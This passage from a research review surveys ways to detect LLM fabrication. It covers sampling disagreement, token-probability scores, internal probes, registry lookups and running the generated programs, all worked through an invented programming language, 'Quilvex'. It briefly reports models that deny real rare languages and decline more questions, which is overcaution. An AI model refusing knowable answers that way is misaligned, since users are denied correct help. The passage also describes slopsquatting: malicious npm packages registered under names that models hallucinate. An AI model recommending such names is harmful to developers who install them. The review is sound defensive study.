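Samples can agree by chance even when the model spreads its probability over several answers, and the token probabilities can reveal this. In the earlier example, the three possible function keywords had probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Three samples will all start with the most likely keyword 42% of the time, and the entropy calculated from those samples is then zero. The entropy calculated from the probabilities is 0.73 nats, which shows that the model could have produced a different keyword.

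Pawar and colleagues built a score called TopK on this idea. For *N* samples, it is

U = (1/*N*) Σ *H*ᵢ + Var(*ℓ*ᵢ),

where *H*ᵢ is the average entropy over the likeliest candidates for each token in sample *i*, and *ℓ*ᵢ is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model chose. The score is high if the model was undecided between tokens, or if it was much more confident in some samples than in others. The table gives GPT-5.4's AUROCs for this score and for the two ways of measuring disagreement.

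| Test | Semantic entropy | Degree of similarity | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions combining several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a short passage | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions about long filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

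TopK did better than semantic entropy on every test, even though OpenAI's service returned only one candidate per token for GPT-5.4. With one candidate, *H*ᵢ is always zero, so the whole improvement came from differences in confidence between samples. Each test had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method.

Pawar and colleagues also tried methods that use both kinds of evidence. One, CoCoA, multiplies a reply's improbability by how much it differs from the other samples, and needs no training. Another, Stacked, is a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Across 26 combinations of model and test, Stacked had or shared the best score in 11 and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. Using Stacked for invented languages would first require marked replies about real and invented ones.

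Token probabilities do not help when a model is confident in a fabricated answer. Among errors whose samples all had the same meaning, between 21% and 56%, depending on the test, had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer. A score that could not distinguish errors from correct answers would give 50%, so TopK ranged from fairly useful to useless. If a model, out of habit, gives `def` a probability of 99% in answer to the Quilvex request, its samples will agree and the probabilities will look like those of a well-known fact.

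### Rewording the question

A model's habit of repeating the same fabricated answer may depend on the exact wording of the question, so rewording it could change the answer. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number. It said no each time, twice giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. But 3691 is prime, and the model said yes when asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one.

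Their method has a model reword a question in up to ten ways, then checks whether the answers match the original answer. On questions about prime numbers, rewording the question gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.66 for repeating it unchanged. On questions about whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. It rose much less on two sets of open-ended questions, from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77.

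The near-perfect scores come from unusually favourable tests. Every number in the first set was prime and the right answer to every senator question was no, so rewording only had to bring out a correct answer that the model could already give. No correct Quilvex program exists, but rewording might still help if the fabricated answer depends on the phrasing. If the task itself suggests Python, though, "reverse a list in Quilvex" and "write Quilvex code that puts a list in the opposite order" would probably both lead to Python. The different framings in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark suggest that rewording can also change how often a model refuses, so a user would need to try the same rewordings on a real language for comparison.

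### Asking a second model

Asking a different model can expose an error that only one model repeats. Darshan and colleagues had 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of them, and Dream's answers varied on 181 (73%) of those 248. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers. Similarly, in Spracklen and colleagues' package study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models compared.

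Checking one of the five newer models against another would not have exposed the 104 invented package names that all five produced, and their agreement could make a user more confident in those names. For Quilvex, agreement would depend on the models' default languages, which differed in Moumoula and colleagues' tests. Two models that default to Python might well agree about Quilvex, while one that defaults to Java would contradict them.

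Zhang and colleagues tried adding a second model to their method, with mixed results. On one of the open-ended sets, the better of two second models raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, but on the other set it lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.73. On a version of the senator test in which every answer was false, rewording alone caught 97% of the errors, while checks with the two second models caught only 21% and 46%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the second models refusing many questions, which left nothing to compare with the original answer. For a question about Quilvex, a refusal would be the second model's most useful reply, but a method that only looks for contradictions would ignore it.

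## The view that existence should be checked directly

The methods so far look for signs of fabrication in a model's answers. Another approach is to check what the request assumes. "Write a function in Quilvex" has no correct answer because Quilvex doesn't exist, but the correct answer to "Is there a programming language called Quilvex?" is no.

On this view, the problem is that the request assumes something exists when it doesn't. Disagreement between answers is an unreliable sign of this, because a model's answers can disagree about a rare but real language and agree about an invented one. Once a user has established that the language Quilvex doesn't exist, whether ten programs match is irrelevant, because all of them are fabrications. The user can check whether Quilvex exists by asking the model, examining the model's internal activity or looking for evidence elsewhere.

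### Asking the model first

The check that takes the least effort is to ask the model in a fresh session whether the language exists, and to request code only if it answers yes. Jung and Gonen found that models reject invented concepts more often when asked whether they exist than when asked what they mean. The gap is especially wide in reasoning models. At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss 20B treated 4% of invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed, but supplied a meaning for 55% when asked what they meant. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9% and 67%.

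With this check, a fabricated meaning gets through only if the model first classifies the term as real. For gpt-oss, that caps the share of fabricated meanings at about 4% instead of 55%. The check would help Gemma 3 12B much less, because Gemma classified 33% of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed.

Most models would presumably answer no if asked whether Quilvex exists. But they may also answer no for a real language they have little information about, as ChatGPT did for Hollywood. Jung and Gonen found that the models that rejected invented concepts most often also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so some of their success may come from declining more often in general.

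The table shows how much this matters. It is based on the assumptions that a model accepts 6% of invented names as real, the rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash on technical terms, and that an unfamiliar name is equally likely to be real or invented. Nobody has measured how often such a model would deny that a rare programming language exists, so the table includes three possible rates.

| Rare real languages that the model denies | If it answers no, chance that the language is invented | If it answers yes, chance that the language is real |
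|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 94% |
| 50% | 65% | 89% |
| 80% | 54% | 77% |

A yes is fairly good evidence even from an overcautious model, but a no from such a model is worth little.

Raj and Sahu (2026) also caution, in *Names Can Hurt*, that a model checking its own recommendation is prone to the same errors that produced it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for Python code and passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B if the first model kept suggesting suspect packages. The larger model also failed to produce code without suspect packages in 71 of 85 cases. Raj and Sahu recommend using a second model from a different family. Their result doesn't show that this would help, since they tested only one pair of models, and only on requests the smaller model had already failed.

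### Training a probe

A model's internal activity may show that it lacks information about Quilvex even when its reply sounds confident. Researchers found features for known and unknown names in Gemma and Claude, which suggests that such a signal exists. To turn it into a detector, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's internal numbers as input.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A simple probe computes

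p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the hidden state, and *w* and *b* are values that the researchers fit to labelled examples, so that *p* is high for one label and low for the other. After that, the probe can score a new question from a single pass through the model.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used this technique to avoid the computation that repeated sampling requires. For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and labelled the question as having high or low semantic entropy. Nobody had to mark the answers right or wrong. The best probes predicted the labels with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did nearly as well using only the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

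In one check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B background passages that made a set of trivia questions much easier. The average entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although the probe had not been trained with such passages. The probes were also useful for finding wrong answers. On unfamiliar question sets, their AUROCs for three small models were 0.08 to 0.11 higher than those of probes trained on right and wrong answers, but they still did worse than sampling.

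These models are now old, and the probe has a more basic problem with Quilvex. It takes less computation than repeated sampling but has the same main weakness, because it predicts whether a model's answers would disagree, not whether Quilvex exists. If a model would write the same Python-like program in all ten samples, even a perfect semantic entropy probe would give it a low score.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

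A probe trained on answers marked for correctness could in principle detect errors that a model repeats. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on hidden states from the middle layers, on the theory that the final layers discard information about confidence that isn't needed to choose the next token. They tested it on three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and four question sets, using GPT-4o to mark the answers.

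The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations when it used only the question. For Qwen2.5 7B, it scored between 0.82 and 0.87, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy. Including the answer raised the probe's scores to between 0.87 and 0.94. Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each combination, which may overstate the probe's performance. But most of its scores stayed between 0.72 and 0.88 when they fixed the layer, trained on one question set and tested on another.

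van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model has hundreds of components called attention heads, each with its own weights. For each head, van Dijk measured how far the weights were from being equal:

D = ln *T* − *H*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *H* is the entropy of the weights. If a head gives four tokens equal weight, D is 0. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, D is about 1.22. A probe then combined the averages from all the heads to predict whether the answer was right.

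In tests on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia and 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts. On the multi-fact questions, the probe scored 0.78 for Mistral 7B, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both scored 0.70. The comparison is not entirely fair, because van Dijk took the two 0.70 scores from another paper and trained the probe on marked answers from the same question set. The two sampling methods don't need marked answers.

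The questions in both studies have right answers, so a high-risk score means that the model will probably answer wrongly. That could be true of a request about Befunge-98 as well as one about Quilvex. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a more specific probe, which classifies each named entity in a long reply as supported or hallucinated. A similar probe for code might identify one invented function in an otherwise genuine program.

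### Measuring whether a model treats a name as real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested more directly whether models treat a thing as real. They gave models text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Tavoxidine is a made-up name. Qwen3-14B's average probability for "real" was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 78 points higher.

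They also trained a probe on unrelated true and false statements, then applied it to statements that various things exist. On average, it scored real things only about 30 points higher than made-up ones in Qwen, and 29 points higher in Llama. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make a worse detector, since close scores can still be in the right order. The probe's AUROC for telling real things from fiction was about 0.84 in both models.

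The real things in these tests included Princess Diana and penicillin, which appear many times in any model's training data, so it is unclear whether either method could distinguish Quilvex from a real but rare language.

Further training can also make the signal less reliable. After Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents to change its behaviour, the model became more likely to treat unrelated fictions as real. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The gap between real and made-up things fell from 87 points to 31, but only to 70 when they trained an earlier version of the model and transferred the changes. So a detector that works on a standard model may fail on one that has been fine-tuned.

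Most of these methods need more access than an ordinary chatbot provides.

| Method | Access to the model | Examples needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the thing exists | Ordinary replies | None |
| Comparing "real" and "fictional" | Token probabilities | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Questions with several sampled answers |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe | Hidden states | Answers marked right or wrong |
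| van Dijk's probe | Attention weights | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Nutter and colleagues' probe | Hidden states | True and false statements |

Commercial services generally don't reveal hidden states or attention weights, so these probes are mainly useful to developers and to people who run open models themselves.

### Looking the name up

All the checks above depend on what the model has learned, whereas a lookup can provide independent evidence. For software, a lookup nearly settles whether a package exists. Python's standard installation command normally fetches packages from PyPI, the main public registry, and fails if PyPI has no package of that name.

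Even this lookup requires some care. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* counted a name as absent only if two different ways of querying the registry both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's reply, because people later register some invented names (about 1% within six months). The new checks removed 26 names from an earlier list of names that all five models had supposedly invented. Those names were correct in the code, because a Python package's import name can differ from its installation name. For example, a programmer installs `Pillow` but imports `PIL`.

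A language's absence from a list is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than a package's absence from a registry. A public package has to be in a registry for the usual install command to find it, but a language needs only a document or program that defines it. Someone could have written Quilvex for one company or university course and never published it. The ISO 639-3 standard lists several thousand human languages but leaves out most constructed ones.

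Jung and Gonen's results show how often a name that looks invented is already in use. Their program assembled 109,573 candidate names, and 31,001 of them (28%) appeared in the collection of 3.4 billion documents. Of those, 3,402 appeared only once, so a slightly smaller collection would have missed some. In a sample of the names they kept, up to 6.9% appeared in the collection under a variant form. A single coined word like Quilvex is probably less likely to be in use than a combination of familiar words, but a search should still include variants such as "Quil-Vex".

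Curated databases can have even larger gaps. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generated test questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and other things, and skipped anything with fewer than three usable facts. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a user checking an unfamiliar name is likely to need information about the kind of obscure thing it skipped.

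Finding a manual or a working compiler is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Either would show that Quilvex exists and let the user check the ten programs. A web page that only mentions the word would not show that the language exists, since Quilvex could be a username or a character in a game, or a language model could have made up the page.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps them reject invented concepts, because the search finds nothing. They warn that searching may be less reliable for rare things with only a few matches and in languages other than English. Some organisations also can't allow web searches, for privacy or security reasons.

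### When the name exists for the wrong reason

A lookup can find a package unrelated to the user's request. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package with that name formats text tables, and its last release was in 2012. The user needs `tabula-py`.

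Attackers create such mismatches deliberately. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that a hacking campaign published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under plausible names like those that models invent. While they were online, each would have passed a simple existence check. Trying one out would have been dangerous, because the malicious code ran as soon as a project imported the package.

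Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, suggest checking names against a list of packages that existed before the model's training data ended. The model can't have learned a newer package's name from the package itself. This check would catch a package that an attacker registered after seeing a model invent its name. It would not catch `tabula`, which is older than any current model, or, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge, malicious packages that were already in the registry. It could also wrongly flag a genuine new package that a chatbot had found through a web search.

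Raj and Sahu added a classifier that examines packages that do exist. Two details, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page, provided 82% of its signal, though an attacker could easily add such a link. Of the 179 warnings from their full system, 90 concerned names already on PyPI, which a bare existence check would have missed. But 46 of those 90 were about `pil` and `faiss`, which match the correct import names for two real packages, `Pillow` and `faiss-cpu`, so many of the warnings may have been false alarms.

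Registered names can mislead model developers too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* discusses a training method that uses a registry to decide which package names a model should stop producing. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method will treat it as valid.

The same thing could happen with Quilvex if someone noticed that models kept describing it and put up a website with a compiler to download. A search would then find the language, but the models' earlier programs would still have been guesses, and the compiler could be malicious.

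### What sampling can add

Supporters of sampling can reply that users often cannot run these checks, because probes require access to the model's internals and lookups require an index that covers the subject. Sampling requires neither and works through an ordinary chat window.

Sampling also tests the content of an answer. A model may correctly answer that Befunge-98 exists and then invent commands for it. An existence check would not catch this, but comparing repeated answers about what the commands do might. Existence checks are most useful when a model writes the same Python-like program for the nonexistent language Quilvex every time, so that the samples show no disagreement. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of question work best together.

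Kossen and colleagues recommend combining lookups with measures of uncertainty. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose doing this with a probe that assesses each question as it arrives. The model answers low-risk questions immediately, and the rest go to a slower process, such as a stronger model or a web search. A user without access to the model's internals could instead take a few repeated samples and search for documentation when the samples disagree. This would save time on familiar languages, but it would miss fabrications that the samples agree on, so an unfamiliar name is worth looking up even when they agree.

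None of this can rule out a private language. If the name Quilvex comes from an old project file, a search may find nothing because the language was only used inside the company, and the model would have no way of knowing about it either. The user would have to ask the people who worked on the project whether a manual exists.

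## Whether disagreement shows fabrication or only many acceptable answers

If a search finds no manual for Quilvex and nobody at the company remembers the language, the user's only remaining evidence is the ten replies, which contain very different programs. Disagreement is a sign of fabrication only if it goes beyond the ordinary variety of correct answers. Ten correct Python programs for reversing a list can also look very different, because Python offers many ways to do it, and ten good translations of one sentence may share few words.

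Questions with one short answer mostly avoid this problem. If two samples name different people as the creator of Python, at least one of them is wrong. A program can be written correctly in many ways, so researchers who study code compare what the programs do when they run.

### Comparing what programs do

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. The model's error is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. They prove that

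incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

Two programs that both give the correct output cannot disagree, so when two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. The error is the chance that any one program is wrong, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most twice the error. If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the model's programs must be wrong at least 15% of the time, and the user can work this out without knowing any correct outputs. Low disagreement does not imply low error, since a model that makes the same mistake in every program has an incoherence of zero.

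Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two widely used sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They sampled ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.6 and ran them on 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on an average of 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval. On tasks with no disagreement, the average error was still 19% for MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 11%. Ranking the models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

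More samples exposed more errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%. A higher temperature also makes correct programs look more varied, but programs that behave alike still count as agreeing.

Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, used the same idea to decide whether to return a program. A model writes many candidate programs and a set of test inputs, without expected outputs. Software runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match. If the largest group's share of the programs reaches a threshold, the user gets a program from that group. Otherwise, the user gets no answer.

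Ravuri tried this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, with 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku for each task. Without the filter, about 65% of answers were wrong. With a threshold of 34%, the method solved 36.8% of the tasks, and 2% of the answers it returned were wrong. With a threshold of 57%, it solved 15.6% and made no errors. Ravuri set these thresholds using the same tasks, so the error rates could be higher on new ones. On HumanEval, with programs from GPT-4o alone, the corresponding thresholds were between 70% and 84%, so a threshold that is safe in one setting may not be in another.

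These figures leave out seven of the original 219 tasks, which accept more than one output, such as a list in any order. Two correct programs for such a task can differ even in their outputs. Including the seven tasks lowers the share solved at a 2% error rate from 36.8% to 31.1%. Valentin and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms also depends on each input having exactly one correct output.

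Agreement can also come from a shared misreading. One HumanEval task calls for a function that sorts integers by the sum of their digits, but does not explain how to treat a minus sign. Most of GPT-4o's programs used the same wrong interpretation until Ravuri added a clarification, after which most used the right one.

### A language that nobody can run

Neither method works for Quilvex, because a program such as `weave reverse <- seq : flip seq ;;` has no defined behaviour.

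Running the programs in whatever language they resemble would be worse. If all ten replies were Python programs like replies 2 and 8, the incoherence would be zero, and Ravuri's method would return a Python program labelled as Quilvex, with 100% confidence. A language model could act as a Quilvex interpreter, but it would have to invent the rules and would probably guess from the word `reverse` that every program reverses a list.

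### Comparing the text instead

The simplest substitute is to measure how much text two programs share. Replies 3 and 6 in the constructed example are

`fn reverse(xs: List) -> List { ret xs.rev() }`

`func reverseList(arr) { return arr.reverse(); }`

Splitting the two programs into words and symbols gives 18 different items, of which six appear in both: `reverse`, the two parentheses, the two braces and the full stop. The overlap is 6/18, or about 33%.

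Reply 2 is the Python function `reverse_list`, which returns `items[::-1]`. Another correct Python program is

`def rev(lst): return list(reversed(lst))`

Together, these two programs contain 15 distinct items and share five of them, so their overlap is also 33%. Two correct programs in one real language therefore get the same score as two programs that contradict each other about an invented language.

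Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, have a related problem. Ravuri points out that changing `<` to `<=` can make a program wrong while barely changing its embedding, and that two programs with the same behaviour can have very different embeddings. Replies 3 and 6 would probably have similar embeddings even though they describe different languages.

A judge model could instead read both programs and decide whether they belong to the same language. *ConlangCrafter* used OpenAI's o3 for a similar task, checking whether translations followed the written grammar of an invented language. o3's scores correlated at 0.68 with those of two doctoral students in linguistics, but the students could see o3's verdicts, which may have influenced them. A judge of Quilvex programs would have no grammar to consult, so it could only guess whether the language allows both `fn` and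 `func`.

Telling the judge that Quilvex does not exist may bias it. Dasu and colleagues gave their judge a note explaining why each request was impossible. The judge often recorded a refusal when a model had used up its output allowance and returned nothing, so they added a fixed rule to classify such replies without the judge.

### Comparing what the programs claim

A more promising approach is to list what each program implies about its language and compare the lists. The table does this for the same two pairs.

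| Feature | Replies 3 and 6 | The two Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword that opens a function | `fn`; `func` | `def` in both |
| Keyword that returns a value | `ret`; `return` | `return` in both |
| Start of the function's body | Brace in both | Colon in both |
| Type of the argument | Stated; not stated | Not stated in either |
| Semicolon after a statement | No; yes | No in both |
| Way to reverse a list | `rev`; `reverse` | `[::-1]`; `reversed` |

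The Python programs differ only in how they reverse a list, and Python supports both ways. The Quilvex programs have only the brace in common. This comparison distinguishes the two pairs, which text overlap could not do.

Replies 3 and 6 may not contradict each other on all five remaining features. Type annotations are optional in Python and semicolons are often optional in JavaScript, so Quilvex could allow both forms. It could also have both a `rev` and a `reverse` method. The two keywords are the best evidence of a contradiction, because languages seldom have two interchangeable words for defining a function or returning a value. Even this conclusion relies on a convention of real languages, since Quilvex has no rules that could determine whether the replies conflict.

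Asking separate questions about the language avoids some of these difficulties, but the choice of question matters. A file extension is a poor choice because several samples could independently guess `.qvx` from the name. The keyword that opens a function has only a few common options, so samples are likely to agree by chance. The designer's name has far more possible answers and is harder to guess from the word Quilvex, although samples may also disagree about who designed a rare real language.

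### Repeated translations

Translation researchers faced the same problem before chatbots became common. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied a small model that translated German into English. It sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. For example, given a sentence about moving into a room and opening the window to enjoy the view, it produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

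One of Guerreiro and colleagues' detectors generated ten more translations of each sentence, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measured how many words they shared with the original translation. Hallucinated translations tended to differ more from the new ones, and the researchers concluded that most hallucinations are unstable. But the model's average log-probability for the words it had chosen detected hallucinations better and required no extra translations.

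In a test of hallucination detectors, professional translators examined 3,415 translations, most of which at least one detector had flagged as suspicious. The translators judged 60% to be correct and only 9% to be hallucinations. Automatic detectors can therefore flag correct translations, although these figures cover several detectors, not just the one that measures dissimilarity.

A further experiment suggests why the hallucinations were unstable. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probabilities, generated ten alternatives for each, and kept the one with the highest automatic quality score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. In most cases, the model could translate the sentence but had produced a bad version the first time, so the samples differed partly because some were right. Ten translations into an invented language might differ just as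 much without any being right.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used the same data but compared each translation with the German sentence instead of with other translations. This largely avoids the problem of multiple correct answers, because all good translations should be close in meaning to the original. Multilingual embeddings from LaBSE gave an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.830 for log-probability and 0.794 for LASER, another embedding system. Both embedding systems learned from text in real languages, so neither has any basis for representing what a sentence in an invented language means.

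Dale and colleagues also measured how much the original sentence influenced each translation. This measure detected translations completely unrelated to the original with an AUROC of 0.987. But a made-up word can depend heavily on the original. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, an early prompt, written in Czech, asked GPT-4 for the word for "animal" in a fantasy language. The Czech word is *zvíře*, and GPT-4 produced *zvířeto*. A detector that looks for words unrelated to the original would miss this, and one that looks for disagreement might miss it too if the model altered the Czech word in the same way each time.

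### Translation when training data are scarce

More recent studies of rare languages find both wild inventions and inventions that follow rules. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. In many cases, a model fabricated its output for an entire set of medical conversations. Some translations were unrelated to the original, while others stayed on topic but invented the content, often with religious themes.

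Such failures can affect only some of a model's translations. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of South Asia. Human annotators found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 15–17% of translations made with ordinary prompts, and in 12.6–13.8% when the prompt included guidance about Sylheti. The remaining translations could still contain other mistakes. When repeated translations of a sentence differ, one may contain invented content, or both may be acceptable.

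Invented Irish words can be more orderly. In *Synthetic Fluency*, GPT-4 and a smaller version of it translated two scientific news articles and a technical talk, inventing 73 verbs and nouns between them. GPT-4 translated "tends to" as *tendeann*, adding an Irish verb ending to the English word. For the verb "code", both models added a present-tense ending to the Irish noun *cód*, but GPT-4 also inserted an extra syllable. A comparison of spelling would count the two verbs as disagreement, although both models made up the word in the same way.

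None of these studies tested translation into a language that exists only as a name, but they suggest that samples could use different words and still share similar grammar. Vocabulary and grammar should therefore be compared separately.

### How much invented languages differ

*ConlangCrafter* measured how much whole invented languages differ in structure. It calculated the share of 16 basic features, such as the order of subject, verb and object, on which an average pair of languages differed. Three models each produced a set of about 20 languages, using a single prompt that asked for a complete language.

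| Set of languages | Average share of features that differ |
|---|---|
| Invented from a single prompt | 25–35% |
| 1,874 natural languages | 43% |
| Invented in stages, with features picked at random | 56–60% |

Languages invented from the single prompt differed from one another on about four to six of 16 features, compared with seven for natural languages. The models' languages were therefore more alike than real ones, even though the models had complete freedom to invent. To produce greater variety, *ConlangCrafter* had the model list ten grammatical features with five options each, then used a random number generator to choose among the options.

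Raising the temperature was less effective. In a version built in stages without the random choices, raising it from 0.6 to 1.4 increased the average difference from 46% to 56%, but the share of translations that followed the language's own rules fell from 59% to 34%. If a detector uses a high temperature to expose disagreement, some of that disagreement may come from samples that contradict themselves.

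The grammars probably resemble one another because models favour familiar patterns. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, had models rearrange English sentences to fit nine specified grammars, and found that common patterns were easier for them than rare ones. The study didn't test which patterns models choose freely, but if they also prefer common ones when nobody specifies a grammar, ten samples could agree on word order and still share no vocabulary.

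### When the user wants an invention

The request "Make up a language called Quilvex and reverse a list in it" could produce the same ten programs as the original request. Any measure of disagreement would then give both sets the same score, so a detector has to examine the request as well as the replies.

*Iconicity in Large Language Models* describes a clear request for invention. GPT-4 had to coin words for a fictional South American tribe, the Tubar, whose words sound like what they mean. For each meaning, it had to describe a suitable sound before coining the word. It chose long vowels and flowing consonants for "movement", which became *Looana*. Czech and German speakers later matched such words to their meanings more accurately than they matched words from distant real languages. The sounds were therefore not arbitrary, even though the words had no basis in any real language. Repeated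 requests might produce similar words for this reason, but the study did not test this.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tried to measure permitted and unsupported invention separately. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks, each with limits. For example, a story could contain new events but had to be consistent with a sheet of facts. They scored the answers automatically, crediting new ideas that the prompt allowed and counting unsupported details as hallucinations.

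Models that invented more within the limits tended to hallucinate less. The correlation was negative on all 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to calculate it, with a median of −0.63. Human ratings supported this only weakly, with an overall correlation of −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. The human raters also accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content as permitted, so the boundary is not always clear. Because each model answered each task only once, the study cannot show whether permitted inventions vary more between samples than unsupported ones.

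Variety can become a problem later, even when the user asked for an invention. Suppose the user saves one of the invented versions of Quilvex and writes a manual for it. The manual now defines the language, so a program from a new session is wrong if it uses different keywords. *ConlangCrafter* helps prevent such inconsistencies by including written grammars in its translation prompts.

### The same task in three languages

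An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model the same task, such as writing a function that reverses a list, in a well-known language (Python), a rare one (Hollywood) and an invented one (Quilvex). Everything else would stay the same, including the model, temperature, number of samples and other wording. Dasu and colleagues' solvable requests are a precedent for this kind of matched comparison.

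The Python samples would show how much correct answers normally vary, and the Hollywood samples how much variation comes from unfamiliarity with a real language. Only if the Quilvex answers disagreed more than the Hollywood ones could the disagreement be a sign that Quilvex does not exist.

Suppose the researchers compare the programs' claims about syntax and find these rates of contradiction between pairs of samples (the numbers are invented).

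| Language | Pairs that contradict each other | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 2% | – |
| Hollywood | 35% | 33 points |
| Quilvex | 50% | 15 points |

The gap between Python and Quilvex is 48 points, but 33 of those points would also appear for a real language that the model knows poorly. Comparing only Python and Quilvex could therefore make disagreement seem a better sign of nonexistence than it is.

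The experiment would need several rare languages and several invented names, with equally few clues in the names, because results from one of each could depend on the particular language or name. Ten samples give 45 pairs, but the pairs share samples and all concern the same language, so adding more languages would be more useful than adding more samples of each.

The choice of rare languages also matters. A model that falls back on Python will appear to know a rare language that resembles it, while samples in a language as strange as Befunge-98 may disagree because the task is difficult. Including both kinds would reveal these effects, and the researchers could check the answers against real manuals. They could also run the programs in the real languages to see how often programs with different text behave differently.

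Researchers could run a similar experiment with human languages by repeatedly asking a model to translate the same text into French, Dinka and an invented language. They would need to compare word order and vocabulary separately, since the translations into the invented language might agree on one and not the other. They would also need speakers of French and Dinka to decide which differences are acceptable, but the invented language would have no speakers to do this.

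## How to count refusals and decide when to raise a flag

Only seven of the ten Quilvex replies contain syntax to compare. The other three are refusals, which are the only correct replies. A score for how much all ten replies differ, however, counts refusals as one more kind of disagreement, so correct behaviour can make the request look more suspect. When nearly every reply is a refusal, the score is too low to reveal the one invented reply.

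### Three ways to score the ten replies

The semantic entropy of ten replies can range from zero to 2.30 nats. Suppose software groups the Quilvex replies by the language they imply and finds three refusals, two matching Python programs (replies 2 and 8) and five programs that each match no other reply.

| Treatment of refusals | Result | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One group among the others | Entropy of 1.83 nats over ten replies | 0.80 |
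| Left out | Entropy of 1.75 nats over seven replies | 0.90 |
| Reported separately | Refusal rate of 30%, and 1.75 nats for the programs | 0.90 for the programs |

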